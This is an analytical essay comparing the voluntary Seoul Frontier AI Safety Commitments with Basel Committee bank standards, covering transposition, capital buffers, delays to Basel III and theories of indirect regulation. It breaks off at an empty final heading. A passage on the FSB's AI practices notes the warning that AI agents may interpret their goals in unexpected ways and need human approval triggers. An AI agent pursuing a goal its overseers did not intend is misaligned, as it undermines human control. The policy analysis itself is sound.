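# AI safety commitments signed by companies and financial standards addressed to regulators

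## What did AI companies sign at Seoul, and what do bank supervisors sign up to in Basel?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a short set of voluntary promises about severe risks from the most advanced AI models, and no government promised to enforce them. Sixteen companies agreed to them in May 2024, on the opening day of a summit that the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea hosted in Seoul. The companies promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, to publish their plans for staying below it, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

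Central bankers and bank supervisors agree on international standards for banks. A supervisor is a public authority with legal power to make or apply rules for banks, inspect them and sanction them. These officials promise one another to write each standard into the law or regulation of their own jurisdiction, which is a country or, where it legislates for its members, the European Union. Banks do not sign the standards, but they obey the domestic rule once it exists.

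Both texts are soft law, meaning written standards that the parties expect each other to follow but that no court enforces as law. A Basel standard is addressed to authorities that can give orders to others, while the Seoul text is addressed to the companies whose own conduct is at issue. This difference affects who answers for a broken promise, who checks that it is kept, and how a promise can become law.

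### The Basel Committee and its Charter

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the main global standards for prudential regulation, the rules on capital, liquidity and risk meant to keep banks from failing. Its *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. All are central banks or authorities formally responsible for supervising banks, so no commercial bank is a member. The United States has four seats (the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation), and China has two (its central bank and the National Financial Regulatory Administration). Russia's central bank is still listed but no longer has access to meetings.

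In its Charter, updated in June 2018, the Basel Committee (2018) asks each member to send a senior official with authority to commit the institution. The officials generally meet three times a year and decide by consensus. A group of central bank governors and heads of supervision oversees the Committee, approves the Charter, appoints the chair and endorses major decisions.

In section 3 of its Charter, the Basel Committee says that it has no formal supranational authority and that its decisions "do not have legal force". It relies instead on seven promises that its members make in section 5. Several are general, such as promoting financial stability and continuing to improve supervision. Two are specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a member has kept them. Members commit to implement and apply the Committee's standards at home within the time the Committee sets, and to undergo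 reviews of whether their domestic rules and practices match the standards.

Under Section 12, the Committee expects each jurisdiction to put a standard into its own legal framework through its own rule-making process, a step known as transposition. The standards are minimums, so a member may be stricter. If a member cannot avoid departing from the literal text, it should seek "the greatest possible equivalence" of the standard and its outcome. The Committee also expects the members' internationally active banks to implement the standards in full, although the banks themselves have made no commitment to do so.

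Under section 17 of its charter, the Basel Committee must consult the public on every draft standard, normally for 90 days, and as a general rule it publishes the replies. The Committee also issues guidelines and "sound practices", which carry less weight than standards. Members are only encouraged to compare the sound practices with their own.

Basel standards do not legally bind supervisors under the Basel Committee's Charter, although people often describe them as binding. If a supervisor lets the Committee's date pass without writing a rule, no bank in that country is in breach, no other member can sue, and the Charter provides for no fine, suspension or expulsion. The Committee does review its membership periodically, but section 4 of the Charter does not tie that review to implementation. The supervisor has broken a promise to its peers, who can examine its rulebook and find the gap.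 This political obligation may still be strong, since the officials who made the promise will meet the same people again in a few months and want them to keep theirs.

### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a wider scope than the Basel Committee, which is one of its members. The Group of Twenty, a forum of large economies, set it up in 2009 to replace a forum that the Group of Seven had created ten years earlier. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and of the bodies that write international standards for banks, insurers, securities markets and accounting. It reported 70 member institutions for the year to March 2024: finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 25 jurisdictions, together with ten international organisations and standard-setting bodies. Unlike the Basel Committee, it includes finance ministries, which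 are closer to legislation.

In Article 6 of the Charter that the Financial Stability Board (2012) adopted, member jurisdictions commit to implement international financial standards and to undergo periodic peer reviews, in which officials of other members assess their compliance. But under Article 23, the Charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The members kept this position when they made the FSB an association under Swiss law. Article 10 of the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Articles of Association* (2013) makes the FSB's decisions non-binding and lets members recuse themselves from activities that do not fit their own legal or policy frameworks. The disclaimer still appears at the front of the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026), published this September.

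### The Seoul text

The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names the first sixteen signatories. Nine are based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025 officials added names to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to twenty.

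It is less clear who wrote the text. In the press release, the two governments say they "secured" the commitments from the companies. Korea's minister, Lee Jong Ho, credited the companies with establishing them in collaboration with both governments, but neither account names a drafter.

AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its editors label the text "proposed" and not yet enacted, but the companies had already agreed to it and no enactment was pending. In the opening lines, the companies undertake to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, in line with "voluntary commitments", and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess severe risks and what it will do about them. The French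 summit opened on 10 February 2025, so the four late signatories had three days to publish one. Several companies missed the date, and some weeks later the *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still listed at least seven signatories without a framework.

Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes. The first five concern the management of risk.

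- **I. Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole lifecycle, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should take account of what the model can do, where it will run and how well the safeguards work. As appropriate, they should also consider evaluations by independent third parties and by their home governments, a home government being that of the country where the company has its headquarters.
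- **II. Thresholds.** Each company sets the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it is adequately reduced, and monitors how close its models come. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate, and stay in line with international agreements that its government has joined. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them.
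- **III. Mitigations.** Companies describe how they will find and apply the measures that keep risk within the thresholds, such as changing how a system behaves or securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.
- **IV. What happens at the threshold.** Companies lay down the procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, and continue developing or deploying it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.
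- **V. Continued investment.** Companies keep improving their ability to do all this, and both contribute to and take into account emerging best practice and international standards.

Paragraph VI, the only one under the second outcome, commits companies to adhere to the first five through internal accountability. They assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and keep their governance under review. Under paragraph VII, they report publicly on implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it, so a company that involves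 no outsiders can comply by saying so.

The promise in IV not to develop or deploy drew the most attention and is the strongest sentence in the document, but how much it restrains a company depends on the surrounding paragraphs. The company sets the threshold under II and judges under IV whether the remaining risk is below it. The opening lines also let signatories change their approaches, which "may evolve" as the science does, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. A developer could therefore raise a threshold that one of its models was about to cross, explain the change in a public update, and still comply with the text. There is a sensible case for the clause, because nobody in 2024 knew how to measure these risks well and a fixed number might have become outdated. The Basel Charter also allows departures, but a member that departs should still aim for an equivalent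 outcome, whereas the Seoul signatories have to explain the change.

All the commitments are also limited to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a strict reading, a signatory has little to do if its best model is less capable than the leading models.

The Seoul commitments repeatedly mention home governments, which may supply evaluations (I), advise on thresholds (II), receive confidential information (VII) and be among the outsiders whose involvement a company explains (VIII). The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and three of those times it qualifies contact with a home government. The text does not require governments to do anything, including legislate, inspect developers or report on how their companies are doing. In a separate ministerial statement at Seoul,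 27 nations and the EU set themselves the aim of developing shared risk thresholds, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. China did not join that statement.

No court enforces either arrangement. A supervisor that does what it agreed in Basel adopts a domestic rule and can sanction banks that break it, whereas a developer that does what it agreed at Seoul publishes a framework that it can revise. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's press release but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

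The Seoul AI Business Pledge of 22 May 2024, from the same week, is sometimes confused with the safety commitments. "The World and Japan" Database preserves the text as *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). The pledge has fourteen original signatories, eight of them also among the sixteen. It is a broad statement about responsible development, sustainability and shared benefits, with no thresholds and no promise to halt.

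### What the Paris and New Delhi summits changed

The companies tied their one deadline to the Paris summit, so Paris was the natural place to review progress or set a new date. Neither seems to have happened. The joint statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is built on science, "solutions" with a focus on open AI models, and policy standards. *The Paris Summit*, a critical commentary from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, found no substantial commitments to AI safety in the statement. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, reports that company safety frameworks were presented offsite, in hotels around the city. The Seoul promises did not lapse, however. In its account for the Paris summit, OpenAI still described its work as in keeping with them, and the UK had added four signatories only days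 before.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced a company pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) called it a landmark outcome of the summit. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes two voluntary promises. Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help policymakers study the effects on jobs and productivity. They will also strengthen the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. The trade site Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists as signatories Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which had all already signed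 the voluntary Seoul commitments, and four Indian developers that had not.

Neither promise concerns severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained to Nolan that issues from child safety to loss of control were raised urgently in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome". The governments' own declaration was also non-binding. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the summit's focus from safety to adoption and development, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) found the same shift across all four summits, starting with Bletchley Park in 2023. The New Delhi promises are less demanding than the Seoul commitments and cover other subjects. The Seoul text has not been renewed or replaced, and the only date in it has passed.

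| | Basel standards | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Central banks and bank supervisors | Twenty companies |
| Drafter | The same authorities, by consensus, after public consultation | The companies with the UK and Korean governments; no named drafter |
| Deadline | One for each standard, which the Committee sets | A safety framework by February 2025; nothing since |
| Checker | Other members, through reviews that each member has agreed to undergo | Nobody in particular; companies report on themselves |
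| Sanction | None in the Charter | None in the text |

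## How does a Basel standard become a rule that binds a bank?

A Basel standard binds banks only once a jurisdiction transposes it into its own rules, and that process can stall at several points. The capital conservation buffer, a layer of capital that banks hold above their minimum requirement, got through every one. It is part of Basel III, the reforms that the Basel Committee drew up after the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

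### Agreement in Basel

During the crisis, some banks kept paying dividends and bonuses while their losses mounted. The Basel Committee addresses this problem in a chapter of its rulebook, *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*. Banks build up extra capital in good times and draw it down as they take losses. A bank that has used part of its buffer can still lend and trade normally, but it must keep some of its earnings instead of paying them out.

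The Committee published a draft in December 2009 and invited comments. The governors and heads of supervision set the buffer at 2.5% of risk-weighted assets in September 2010, and the final text followed that December. The governors and heads of supervision phased the buffer in between 2016 and 2019 so that banks could build it out of profits. The Committee's current Charter was adopted after the buffer but prescribes much the same order: a 90-day consultation, a decision by consensus, the governors' endorsement and a date for implementation. Because the Committee cannot outvote a member, each authority that later has to write the rule has at least not blocked it.

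### Two ways of writing the rule at home

The European Union split Basel III between two laws in 2013. It put the minimum ratios into the Capital Requirements Regulation, which, as an EU regulation, applies directly to banks in every member state. It put the buffer into the Capital Requirements Directive, which, as a directive, obliges each member state to reach a result through its own legislation. The buffer therefore reached a German bank, for example, through German law.

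In the EU, the European Commission proposes the laws that implement Basel standards, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt them. None of these three institutions is a member of the Basel Committee, but the European Central Bank and several national supervisors are. The officials who promise to implement a standard therefore depend on legislators to enact it.

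In the United States, the agencies that commit to a Basel standard also write the rule that implements it, under powers that Congress has given them. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed their version of Basel III in 2012. They split it into three notices so that people could focus their comments on the parts that affected them, and took comments until 7 September (OCC, *Regulatory Capital Rules*, 2012). In the final rule, published in 2013 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the agencies replied to objections about cost, competition and specific points such as mortgages and insurance. The rule then sets out the buffer and a timetable for compliance. Banks could therefore object both in Basel and in the United States.

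### A bank that falls short

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of common equity. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and other assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. A safe government bond may count for nothing, and a risky loan for its full value or more. Common equity is roughly the money shareholders have paid in plus the profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses first.

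Dividing the bank's $12 billion of common equity by $200 billion gives a ratio of 6%. The Basel Committee's minimum is 4.5%, or $9 billion for this bank, so it has $3 billion more than the minimum. The 2.5% buffer adds another $5 billion, which raises the target to 7%, or $14 billion, and leaves the bank $2 billion short. The share of earnings it must keep depends on how much of the buffer it is missing. In the table below, the ratios and percentages are the Committee's, and the middle column converts them into dollars for this bank.

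| Common equity ratio | Common equity of this bank | Earnings it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | $9bn to $10.25bn | 100% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | Up to $11.5bn | 80% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | Up to $12.75bn | 60% |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | Up to $14bn | 40% |
| Above 7% | More than $14bn | 0% |

At a common equity ratio of 6%, the bank must keep 60% of its earnings. If it earns $3 billion, it keeps $1.8 billion and may pay out up to $1.2 billion in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. Its common equity rises from $12 billion to $13.8 billion. If its risk-weighted assets have not grown, its ratio is then 6.9%, and it has to keep only 40% of the next period's earnings. A bank that wants to pay out more than these limits allow can do so if it raises new capital from investors equal to the excess. A bank with no earnings and a ratio below 7% may not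 make any net payouts.

The 60% figure assumes that the bank also has enough capital of other kinds. Besides the 4.5% minimum for common equity, a bank must meet a 6% minimum for Tier 1 capital, which is common equity plus certain instruments that can absorb losses while the bank is still running, and an 8% minimum for total capital. Common equity used to fill a gap in either of these does not count towards the buffer. If the bank in the example had no other Tier 1 capital, all of its $12 billion would go towards the 6% minimum, so it would have no buffer left and would have to keep all its earnings. The American rule, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), produces the same result by a different formula. It defines the buffer as the smallest of several gaps, including those between common equity and its minimum and between Tier 1 capital and its minimum. The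 Federal Reserve also gives large banks individual buffers based on stress tests, and applies 2.5% until a bank has received its own.

The bank's own supervisor, not the Basel Committee, collects its figures and can stop its dividend under domestic law. In the euro area, that supervisor is the European Central Bank for the largest banks and a national authority for most others. In the United States, the three agencies divide the work. Inspection matters because the ratio depends on how the bank has weighted its assets. If examiners found that this bank had weighted some loans too lightly, and that its risk-weighted assets were really $210 billion, its ratio would drop to 5.7% and it would have to keep 80% of its earnings.

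The limit on payouts is the mildest of the sanctions. Under the Basel text, supervisors can also set a deadline for a bank to leave the buffer range, and they should ensure that its capital plan rebuilds the buffer in a reasonable time. If a bank falls below the minimum, domestic regulators can use harsher powers. The American rule of 2013 ties the new ratios to "prompt corrective action", a series of increasingly severe steps that regulators must take against a deposit-taking bank as its capital falls. The bank's shareholders and staff bear the cost of these sanctions, although neither they nor the bank made any commitment in Basel.

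### The package that arrived late

The Committee agreed the last part of Basel III in 2017. Members were due to have it in force on 1 January 2023, after a one-year postponement during the pandemic. Regulators can change how much capital banks need by changing either the required ratio or the way banks calculate risk-weighted assets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2017 package mostly changes the calculation, so a bank that meets 7% under the old method may fall short under the new one.

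The **United States** still had no final rule at the start of December 2026. The agencies' first proposal, in July 2023, would have raised the capital of large banks by as much as 20%, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report, and the banks lobbied hard against it. On 19 March 2026 the agencies issued a replacement, which Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* calls the second full attempt. The law firm Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* reports an estimated cut in common equity requirements of up to 4.8% for the largest banks and 7.8% for community banks. The firm adds that critics of the 2023 version thought it went beyond what the Basel Committee had asked for.

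The new proposal contained no date for compliance (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote before the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). She also acknowledged that the rules were long overdue (Capital, *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*, in Turkish). Litigation may delay them further. The advocacy group Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of Wall Street banks to shape the proposal. The Federal Reserve has asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

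The **United Kingdom** has finished most of its rule-making. In September 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, delayed its start date by six months to 1 January 2026. In January 2025 it delayed the date again, to 1 January 2027, to allow "greater clarity to emerge" about American plans, as MNI's *BOE* (2025) reported. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) contains the final rules, but in June 2026 the PRA was still consulting on changes to the rules for banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses. Those rules take effect on 1 January 2028, and the changes are partly meant to keep them in line with those of other big trading centres.

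The **European Union** has applied all of Basel III except the rules on trading risk since 1 January 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. The Commission had already delayed the trading rules by two years, the longest deferral that EU law allowed. In June 2026 it adopted a further measure for 2027 to 2029, with a multiplier that cancels out the increase for banks whose capital requirements would otherwise rise under the new rules. Parliament and the Council had three months to object, or six with an extension. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* describes the measure simply as a three-year delay, agreed with the European Central Bank, to see what the US and UK would do. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, had reported in May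 that the Commission wanted permanent amendments to the trading rules, again to keep European banks level with American ones. The details were still undecided on 3 December, when Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, described what traders were asking for.

The United States fell behind first, and the UK and the EU cited its delay as a reason for their own. Supervisors keep their Basel promises partly because they expect others to do the same. When a member as large as the United States does not, keeping those promises starts to look like a disadvantage for a supervisor's own banks. It also made little difference whether regulators or legislators wrote the rule. The American agencies could write it without new legislation, but they are further behind than the EU, which needed it.

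The Committee has few ways to hurry members that are late in adopting the 2017 package. It can monitor progress, review members' rules and take the matter to the governors' group, but the governors and heads of supervision in that group run the institutions that are late. It could set a new date, but only with the late members' agreement. The Charter does not let it bypass a bank's supervisor and impose the package on the bank directly. The delay concerns only that package. Banks in all three jurisdictions still have to meet the 4.5% minimum and hold a conservation buffer, and their supervisors can enforce both.

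### Standards that speak to the firms themselves

The Basel Committee addresses its standards to banks as well as to the supervisors who promise to implement them. It expects "internationally active banks" to implement the standards and writes many of them as orders to banks. The minimum ratios, for example, begin "Banks must meet the following requirements at all times". Other passages are addressed to authorities. When one member raises its countercyclical buffer, an extra layer of capital for periods of excessive lending, the other members must apply the same rate, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' lending in that country. Still, an American bank could ignore the 2017 calculations in December 2026 without breaking any rule.

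The Financial Stability Board (FSB) went further in this direction on 15 October 2026, when it published its final sound practices for financial institutions on the responsible adoption of artificial intelligence. In its June draft, which covered "all types of financial institutions", the FSB strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to consult the practices when deciding on strategy, technology and risk. Of the twelve practices, PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) counts four on governance, including the board's responsibility for the overall approach, and eight on managing risk from an AI system's introduction to its retirement.

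The FSB changed the text after consultation, mostly the parts on AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The FSB also dropped a draft line about treating AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

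No bank signed these practices, and no authority promised to transpose them. The FSB said in June that it did not mean them as an international standard, as the law firm Orrick (2026) noted. They are therefore formally weaker than a Basel standard, and they are not backed by a public promise like the one AI companies made at Seoul. Their force depends on supervisors, who may start asking banks how their controls compare. Skadden, another law firm, expects the practices to influence supervision and advises clients to measure themselves against them (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). At least one senior supervisor was already involved. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) addressed its comments on the June draft to Michelle Bowman, who oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve and chaired the FSB's committee on supervisory cooperation.

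The practices concern financial firms' use of AI. The FSB did not design them for the risks of frontier models, although it thought some would help with those risks. The practices affect an AI developer only indirectly, when a bank buys the developer's model and the supervisor asks how the bank manages its suppliers.

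## What do theories of indirect regulation say about the two arrangements?

The Basel Committee's standards reach banks through supervisors, but the Seoul commitments have no such intermediary. Political scientists have two related theories about governing through others. Both help explain what the Seoul commitments lack, but one makes it doubtful that bank supervisors are really intermediaries.

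### Rule-makers, intermediaries and targets

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) models regulation as a relationship between three parties: a regulator (R), an intermediary (I) and a target (T). People usually think only of the regulator, which makes a rule, and the target, which has to follow it. In the RIT model, an intermediary is any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors for imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who help to check the imports. Regulators can be private too. Fairtrade International sets voluntary standards for producers, and a separate organisation, FLOCERT, certifies that the producers meet them.

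Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack, such as people on the ground, expertise, independence or legitimacy in the eyes of those being regulated. An intermediary may explain a vague rule, monitor compliance and tell the regulator which parts of the rule do not work. Some intermediaries adapt a rule so much that they become secondary regulators.

Basel fits this model fairly well. The Committee makes the standard, the supervisor is the intermediary and the bank is the target. Supervisors have inspectors and legal powers, whereas the Committee has a small office in Basel whose staff are mostly on loan from its members. Many supervisors also write the domestic rule, which makes them secondary regulators as well.

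Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets and applies its own thresholds, so it occupies all three positions. The closest case that Abbott and colleagues discuss is Responsible Care, a programme in which a chemical industry association makes rules for its own members. But the Seoul text does not create an association, which would have somewhat different interests from any single member and could hire independent monitors.

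### How intermediaries get captured

In the RIT model, capture means that one party dominates another and restricts its freedom to do its regulatory job. The familiar case is an industry that dominates its regulator. Adding an intermediary creates three more possibilities: the target can capture the intermediary, the intermediary can capture the regulator, or the regulator can capture the intermediary.

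In a well-known failure of indirect regulation, bank regulators let credit rating agencies assess the risk of financial instruments for capital requirements. The agencies made enormous profits, and after the financial crisis many people thought they had favoured private interests and done the job badly. Another example is the deadly 2012 fire in a Karachi factory that accredited private auditors had recently certified.

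Who pays the auditor matters a great deal, because a company that pays for its own audit and can choose among competing auditors can threaten to take its business elsewhere. Accreditation, rotation and an auditor's concern for its reputation all reduce this risk. Intermediaries also have their own interests. Inspection firms prefer "desk audits" of documents to site visits, which cost more, and they urge regulators to write rules that inspectors can check on paper. Auditors of AI companies would face the same temptation, because reading a safety framework is much easier than testing a model.

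Control by the regulator can be useful if it keeps an intermediary from drifting from the regulator's goals or from serving the targets. It can also backfire. Targets may stop trusting an auditor they see as part of the regulator, and a regulator may set up a weak intermediary just to appear active.

The worry with Basel is that banks will capture their supervisor. Better Markets makes roughly this claim in its lawsuit over the Federal Reserve's meetings with Wall Street. The chain of delays to the 2017 package suggests that pressure on one large supervisor may be enough to weaken a standard everywhere, although in theory banks would have to win over many supervisors.

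### Orchestration and its alternatives

Abbott and Snidal also helped to develop the other theory, which they set out with two other political scientists in the chapter *Orchestration* (2015). The chapter sorts governance by whether the governor deals with the target directly or through somebody else, and by whether it has hard control or only soft influence over the party it deals with. "Soft" here describes the relationship between the parties, whereas in "soft law" it describes the legal status of a text.

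| | Hard control | Soft influence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Hierarchy | Collaboration |
| Indirect | Delegation | Orchestration |

*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) compares the two indirect modes, delegation and orchestration. In delegation, a governor grants authority to an agent and can take it away. In orchestration, the governor finds an intermediary that already shares its goal and supports it with money, guidance or public endorsement. The governor can withdraw this support but cannot give the intermediary orders.

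Delegation and orchestration tend to fail in different ways. A delegate may be able to do the job but unwilling to do it properly. From the 1980s, many municipalities hired private companies to run their water supplies, then took the service back after finding that the companies underinvested in maintenance. An orchestrator is more likely to end up with a willing partner that lacks the ability to help. In Kosovo after the war, foreign donors supported multi-ethnic organisations that shared their aim of reconciliation, but these organisations had little influence because they refused to take sides. If the partner can do nothing useful, orchestration becomes a pretence of governing, or "whitewashing".

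Abbott and colleagues expect orchestration when a governor has little power to command, or when others could block a formal grant of authority. It also suits governors that want to avoid blame, and tasks that depend on the third party's independence. Governors are more likely to delegate when a goal is important enough to justify the burden of hard control.

For international organisations the theory has six more specific hypotheses, which Viola (2015), in *Orchestration by design*, tested on the Group of Twenty (G20).

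| Hypothesis | Orchestration is likelier when | Viola's finding on the G20 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The organisation cannot regulate the targets itself | Fits: it has no staff and no rule-making mandate |
| Availability | Suitable intermediaries exist | Fits: there were so many that they needed a coordinator |
| Focality | Other bodies look to the organisation for leadership | Fits, especially once heads of government began to attend in 2008 |
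| Entrepreneurship | The organisation's staff culture is open and creative | Hardly applies, though informality made it flexible |
| Goal divergence | Member states disagree about the aims | Fits: all wanted some regulation but differed on how much |
| Oversight | Member states leave the organisation some freedom | Does not fit: the members control it completely |

Viola explains the last result by arguing that governments liked the G20 because it was weak. They could use it to steer financial regulation without creating a stronger institution that might constrain them.

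The G20's dealings with accounting bodies show how much an orchestrator can achieve. In 2009 its leaders asked the international and American standard-setters to finish merging their accounting rules by June 2011. The G20 had no authority over either board, but both took the request seriously and sent the G20 progress reports. They missed the deadline, which the leaders extended repeatedly.

### Is the Basel Committee an orchestrator or a club?

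Viola treats the G20 as the orchestrator, the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board as intermediaries, and states as the main targets. She has good evidence that the G20 orchestrated the two bodies. It asked both to develop rules for the largest financial institutions and endorsed their work, but neither was under its command.

The link between the Committee and the supervisors is different because the supervisors are the Committee's own members, whereas an orchestrator enlists a third party that is free to refuse. The supervisors make the Committee's decisions, their heads oversee it, and they lend it most of its staff, so without them it would have hardly anyone to act as orchestrator.

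Collaboration seems the better description, since the members bind themselves directly and softly. Viola also calls the G20 governments' joint response to the 2008 crisis collaboration, when they agreed to expand spending and avoid protectionism. The supervisor then has hard, direct control over the bank, which is hierarchy. Where legislators write the rule and empower a supervisor to enforce it, as in the EU, the arrangement also involves delegation.

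If the Committee is a club, the main danger is that members who can keep a promise choose not to. That is closer to what happened with the 2017 package, which the American agencies had the power to adopt on time but did not. This case doesn't settle whether the Committee is a club, because Abbott and colleagues also warn that an orchestrator's partners can lose interest and defect.

Orchestration does describe the Basel Committee's relationship with supervisors outside its membership. Under its Charter, the Committee aims to promote its standards beyond member countries, and it meets other supervisors through a consultative group and a conference every two years. Those supervisors have made no promises and can adopt or ignore its standards.

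### Seoul as collaboration

The British and Korean governments dealt with the companies directly and had no power to compel most of them. Only two of the twenty signatories, Naver and Samsung, have their headquarters in either country, and neither government could tell a company in California how to train a model there. Because the arrangement was direct and soft, it was collaboration, like the promises that Basel's members make to each other. Unlike Basel's members, who can command the banks beneath them, the Seoul companies made promises about their own conduct.

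Developers are partly intermediaries too, because the mitigations they promise include preventing their customers from misusing a model. But their promise not to develop a model whose risk is too high concerns only their own conduct.

The AGORA copy of the Seoul text allows for intermediaries. The outside evaluations in paragraph I may come from bodies that home governments choose, and the companies affirm that they will encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. To play the role that supervisors play for the Basel standards, an intermediary would need a mandate to check compliance, access to the models and some sanction it could impose. Each candidate lacks at least one of these.

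**AI safety institutes** are public bodies that study and test advanced AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that all have state sponsors but differ in structure, staffing and regulatory authority. The Seoul text gives none of them a mandate and leaves companies to decide on contact with them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) classed the institutes' audits as one-off exercises without continuous access, but suggested that they might become more regular. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records that the institutes' international network, which has since dropped the word "safety" from its name, published areas of consensus on automated evaluations in February 2026. Shared methods add expertise but do not oblige a developer to hand over a model.

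Institutes also belong to particular governments. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* points out that states accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency only if they do not see the agency as the tool of any one state. A Chinese developer could reasonably have the same concern about an American or British institute.

**Private auditors** can get deep access by contract, but the developer decides whether to sign and usually pays for the audit. Auditors could refuse to certify a developer, but the Seoul text attaches no consequence to a refusal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends several protections against capture, including accreditation and an oversight board modelled on the American body that oversees company auditors, with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. It also warns that fear of liability may lead auditors to turn down the riskiest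 systems, where an independent assessment would be most valuable.

Civil-society graders appoint themselves and rely mostly on what companies publish. The only sanction they can impose is bad publicity, which can still matter. In the regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model, a regulator may require disclosure because it expects campaigners to use the information, even without a formal agreement with them. Paragraph VII of the Seoul text, on public reporting, can work this way, as when METR's list made it easy to see which signatories had no framework. However, the paragraph also lets companies withhold sensitive information, which weakens this check.

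*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines another possibility, cloud companies. They could in principle cut off a developer's access to computing power, which none of the others can do. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the largest cloud companies, have themselves signed the Seoul commitments.

### What writers on AI have done with these ideas

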